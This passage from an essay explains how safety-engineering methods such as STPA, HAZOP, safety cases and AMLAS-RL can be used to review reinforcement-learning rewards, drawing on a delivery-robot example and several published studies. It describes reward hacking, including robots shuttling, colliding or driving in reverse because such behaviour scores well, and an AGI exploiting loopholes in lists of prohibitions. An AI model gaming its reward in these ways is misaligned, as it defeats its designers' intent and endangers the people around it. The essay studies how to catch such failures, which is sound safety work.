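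The delivery robot's base policy could be a person steering it by remote control. Under the original reward, the best policy takes 600 seconds to deliver a parcel that the person could deliver in about 100, so the reward clearly fails this standard. After the designers repair the progress bonus, the best policy on a clear street is to deliver promptly, so the reward passes there. It still ranks hitting someone above standing still, but this changes the result only if the team's model includes situations such as a blocked pavement, where collision can become the best option. Even this standard therefore depends on which situations the team thought to include.

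### Can anyone specify a general agent?

The delivery robot has a narrow job, but researchers disagree about whether engineering methods can work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual work. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. Achiam had called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices a serious mistake and urged researchers to write specifications hundreds of pages long, listing desired behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area of use.

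Byrnes, who previously worked at an engineering firm, replies that these practices start from knowing exactly what a device should do in every relevant situation. Engineers can specify how often a sensor should report and how much noise is acceptable. Nobody can do the same for an AGI that founds and runs a company, because much of its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, no one could have told him how to run a cloud computing business. Byrnes still considers rigorous engineering essential, because some situations will allow no second attempt. He thinks any workable specification would probably describe an AGI's motivation instead of its individual actions, but says nobody yet knows how to write one.

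One commenter objects, using STPA, that designers only need to specify what the system must not do. Engineers can name an unwanted outcome, such as a lightning strike, and treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state that the design must prevent. Byrnes had already answered a version of this objection, arguing that an AGI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, the single instruction "Don't do bad things" would work just as well.

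That answer is a stronger objection to using a list to control an AGI than to using one to review its reward. Reviewers can at least use "Do not mislead customers" to ask whether the reward would favour a company that misleads its customers, whereas "Don't do bad things" gives them nothing to check. A list of harms can also cover methods nobody has foreseen, since "injury to a person" includes injuries caused by machines that don't exist yet.

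Byrnes's argument counts against any claim that such a review is complete. In the lightning example, engineers have to know that thunderstorms are dangerous. When an agent acts in a changed world with new technology, identifying the dangerous states is the hard part. Another commenter suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as refusing to help with certain kinds of hacking. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a dry indoor track, because a system that works 99.99% of the time there may fail in the cold and rain. The trust a list deserves therefore depends largely on how closely the conditions of use will resemble those the reviewers considered.

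### Harm that the intent allows

Even a complete list of differences between the reward and the intent would not cover every harm the system could cause. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI researchers confuse being safe with doing what people intended. In safety engineering, a requirement describes what stakeholders need, while safety means preventing harm to people, property and the environment. A system can cause harm by meeting its requirements, so Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment however good the intentions are.

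The delivery robot's designers might want 500 robots on the pavements of one town, each delivering promptly and hitting nobody. If the reward ranks behaviour exactly as they wish, the list of specification failures is empty, even though the robots may block people in wheelchairs. The first section's definition of intent includes everyone affected, but it covers this case only if somebody asks wheelchair users and gives their answer some weight. People may also fail to foresee a harm, or may want something that harms others. Starting from losses, as in STPA, helps because analysts can write down "people cannot use the pavement" without first deciding whether it conflicts with anybody's intent.

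Khlaaf also considers FMEA better suited to hardware than to AI, and proposes an alternative that begins by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system should work properly. Without one, general-purpose models have too many possible uses for anyone to assess their risks in practice. Defining the conditions also helps with a list of reward failures. A team can much more easily defend a claim to have examined one delivery robot on the pavements of a named town in daylight than a claim to have examined delivery robots in general.

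### The list as evidence in a safety case

Companies in safety-critical industries often have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outline one for systems that continue to learn while in use. The main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and the case must define "acceptably safe", the system, its environment and the people affected. The argument then rests on four claims:

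- the system's current configuration is safe;
- it can change its behaviour in response to rewards without introducing new hazards;
- if it cannot do so, it can move safely to a fail-safe state;
- that state is itself safe.

The choice of reward and cost affects the first two claims. An overly protective choice may remove most of the benefit of using reinforcement learning, and a lax one increases the risk. Bragg and Habli leave the supporting evidence for later work. They also say it is difficult to foresee every way a learning system could fail, so they want designers to monitor the system for early warnings during use.

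A list of reward failures can support some claims in a safety case better than others. The table below shows how the delivery robot's designers might use their list.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The team examined every part of the specification | A worksheet with a finding or a reason in every cell | A fault that involves several parts |
| No listed behaviour scores higher than the intended trip | Calculated returns | A situation missing from the calculations |
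| Few serious failures are missing from the list | An estimate from two teams | Blind spots that both teams share |
| The trained robot does not show the listed behaviours | Tests aimed at each behaviour | Conditions that the tests leave out |

A claim that the specification has no other failures does not belong in the table, because no available evidence could support it. Each entry can also suggest a warning sign to monitor. For example, a rise in the distance driven backwards could mean the robot has started shuttling.

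*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) provides a fuller procedure called AMLAS-RL, adapted from an existing method for machine learning. It has six stages: setting the scope, defining safety requirements, planning the training data and tests, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if one fails.

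Their example is a simulated vehicle that carries goods to a destination past one obstacle and several zones that could damage the goods. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. In the first stage, the researchers used a HAZOP and found that spending about 20 steps or more in the zones would put the goods at substantial risk. They then required the vehicle to arrive with energy left on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in the zones, and hit the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. They designed the reward function three stages later. It rewards the vehicle for getting closer to the destination and penalises it for entering a zone or hitting the obstacle.

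A separate verification team tested the trained vehicle using a plan the developers had not seen. In some tests, the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| Test | Missions | Arrived with energy left | Average steps in zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random start | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, start near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

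Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails the arrival and zone requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise returning to the planning stage. The developers' arrival rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 63%, and the 57.6% rate near the obstacle with one between about 51% and 64%. These tests therefore don't establish whether the vehicle meets the 60% requirement in either case. The increase in time spent in the zones is larger, but the requirement limits the time on each mission and the researchers report only averages. An average of 15.5 steps could include many missions that exceeded 20.

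The example shows the value of having one team design tests without the other's involvement, since the developers' average results had looked acceptable. The example does not test a list of reward failures, because the HAZOP was done on the vehicle's task before the reward existed. AMLAS-RL leaves reward hacking mainly to the later stages. In one hypothetical case, the developers discover at deployment that the vehicle has learned to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads. The team could review the reward with guide words at the training stage, just before training starts, and record the review in the development log that AMLAS-RL already requires.

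Testing also lets the team check its list afterwards. Suppose tests of the trained delivery robot reveal five unwanted behaviours that score well, four of which were on the list. That suggests the team found about 80% of the failures this training run produced, although with only five cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. If the company keeps this record for every project, it will gradually establish the detection rate that published research does not yet provide.
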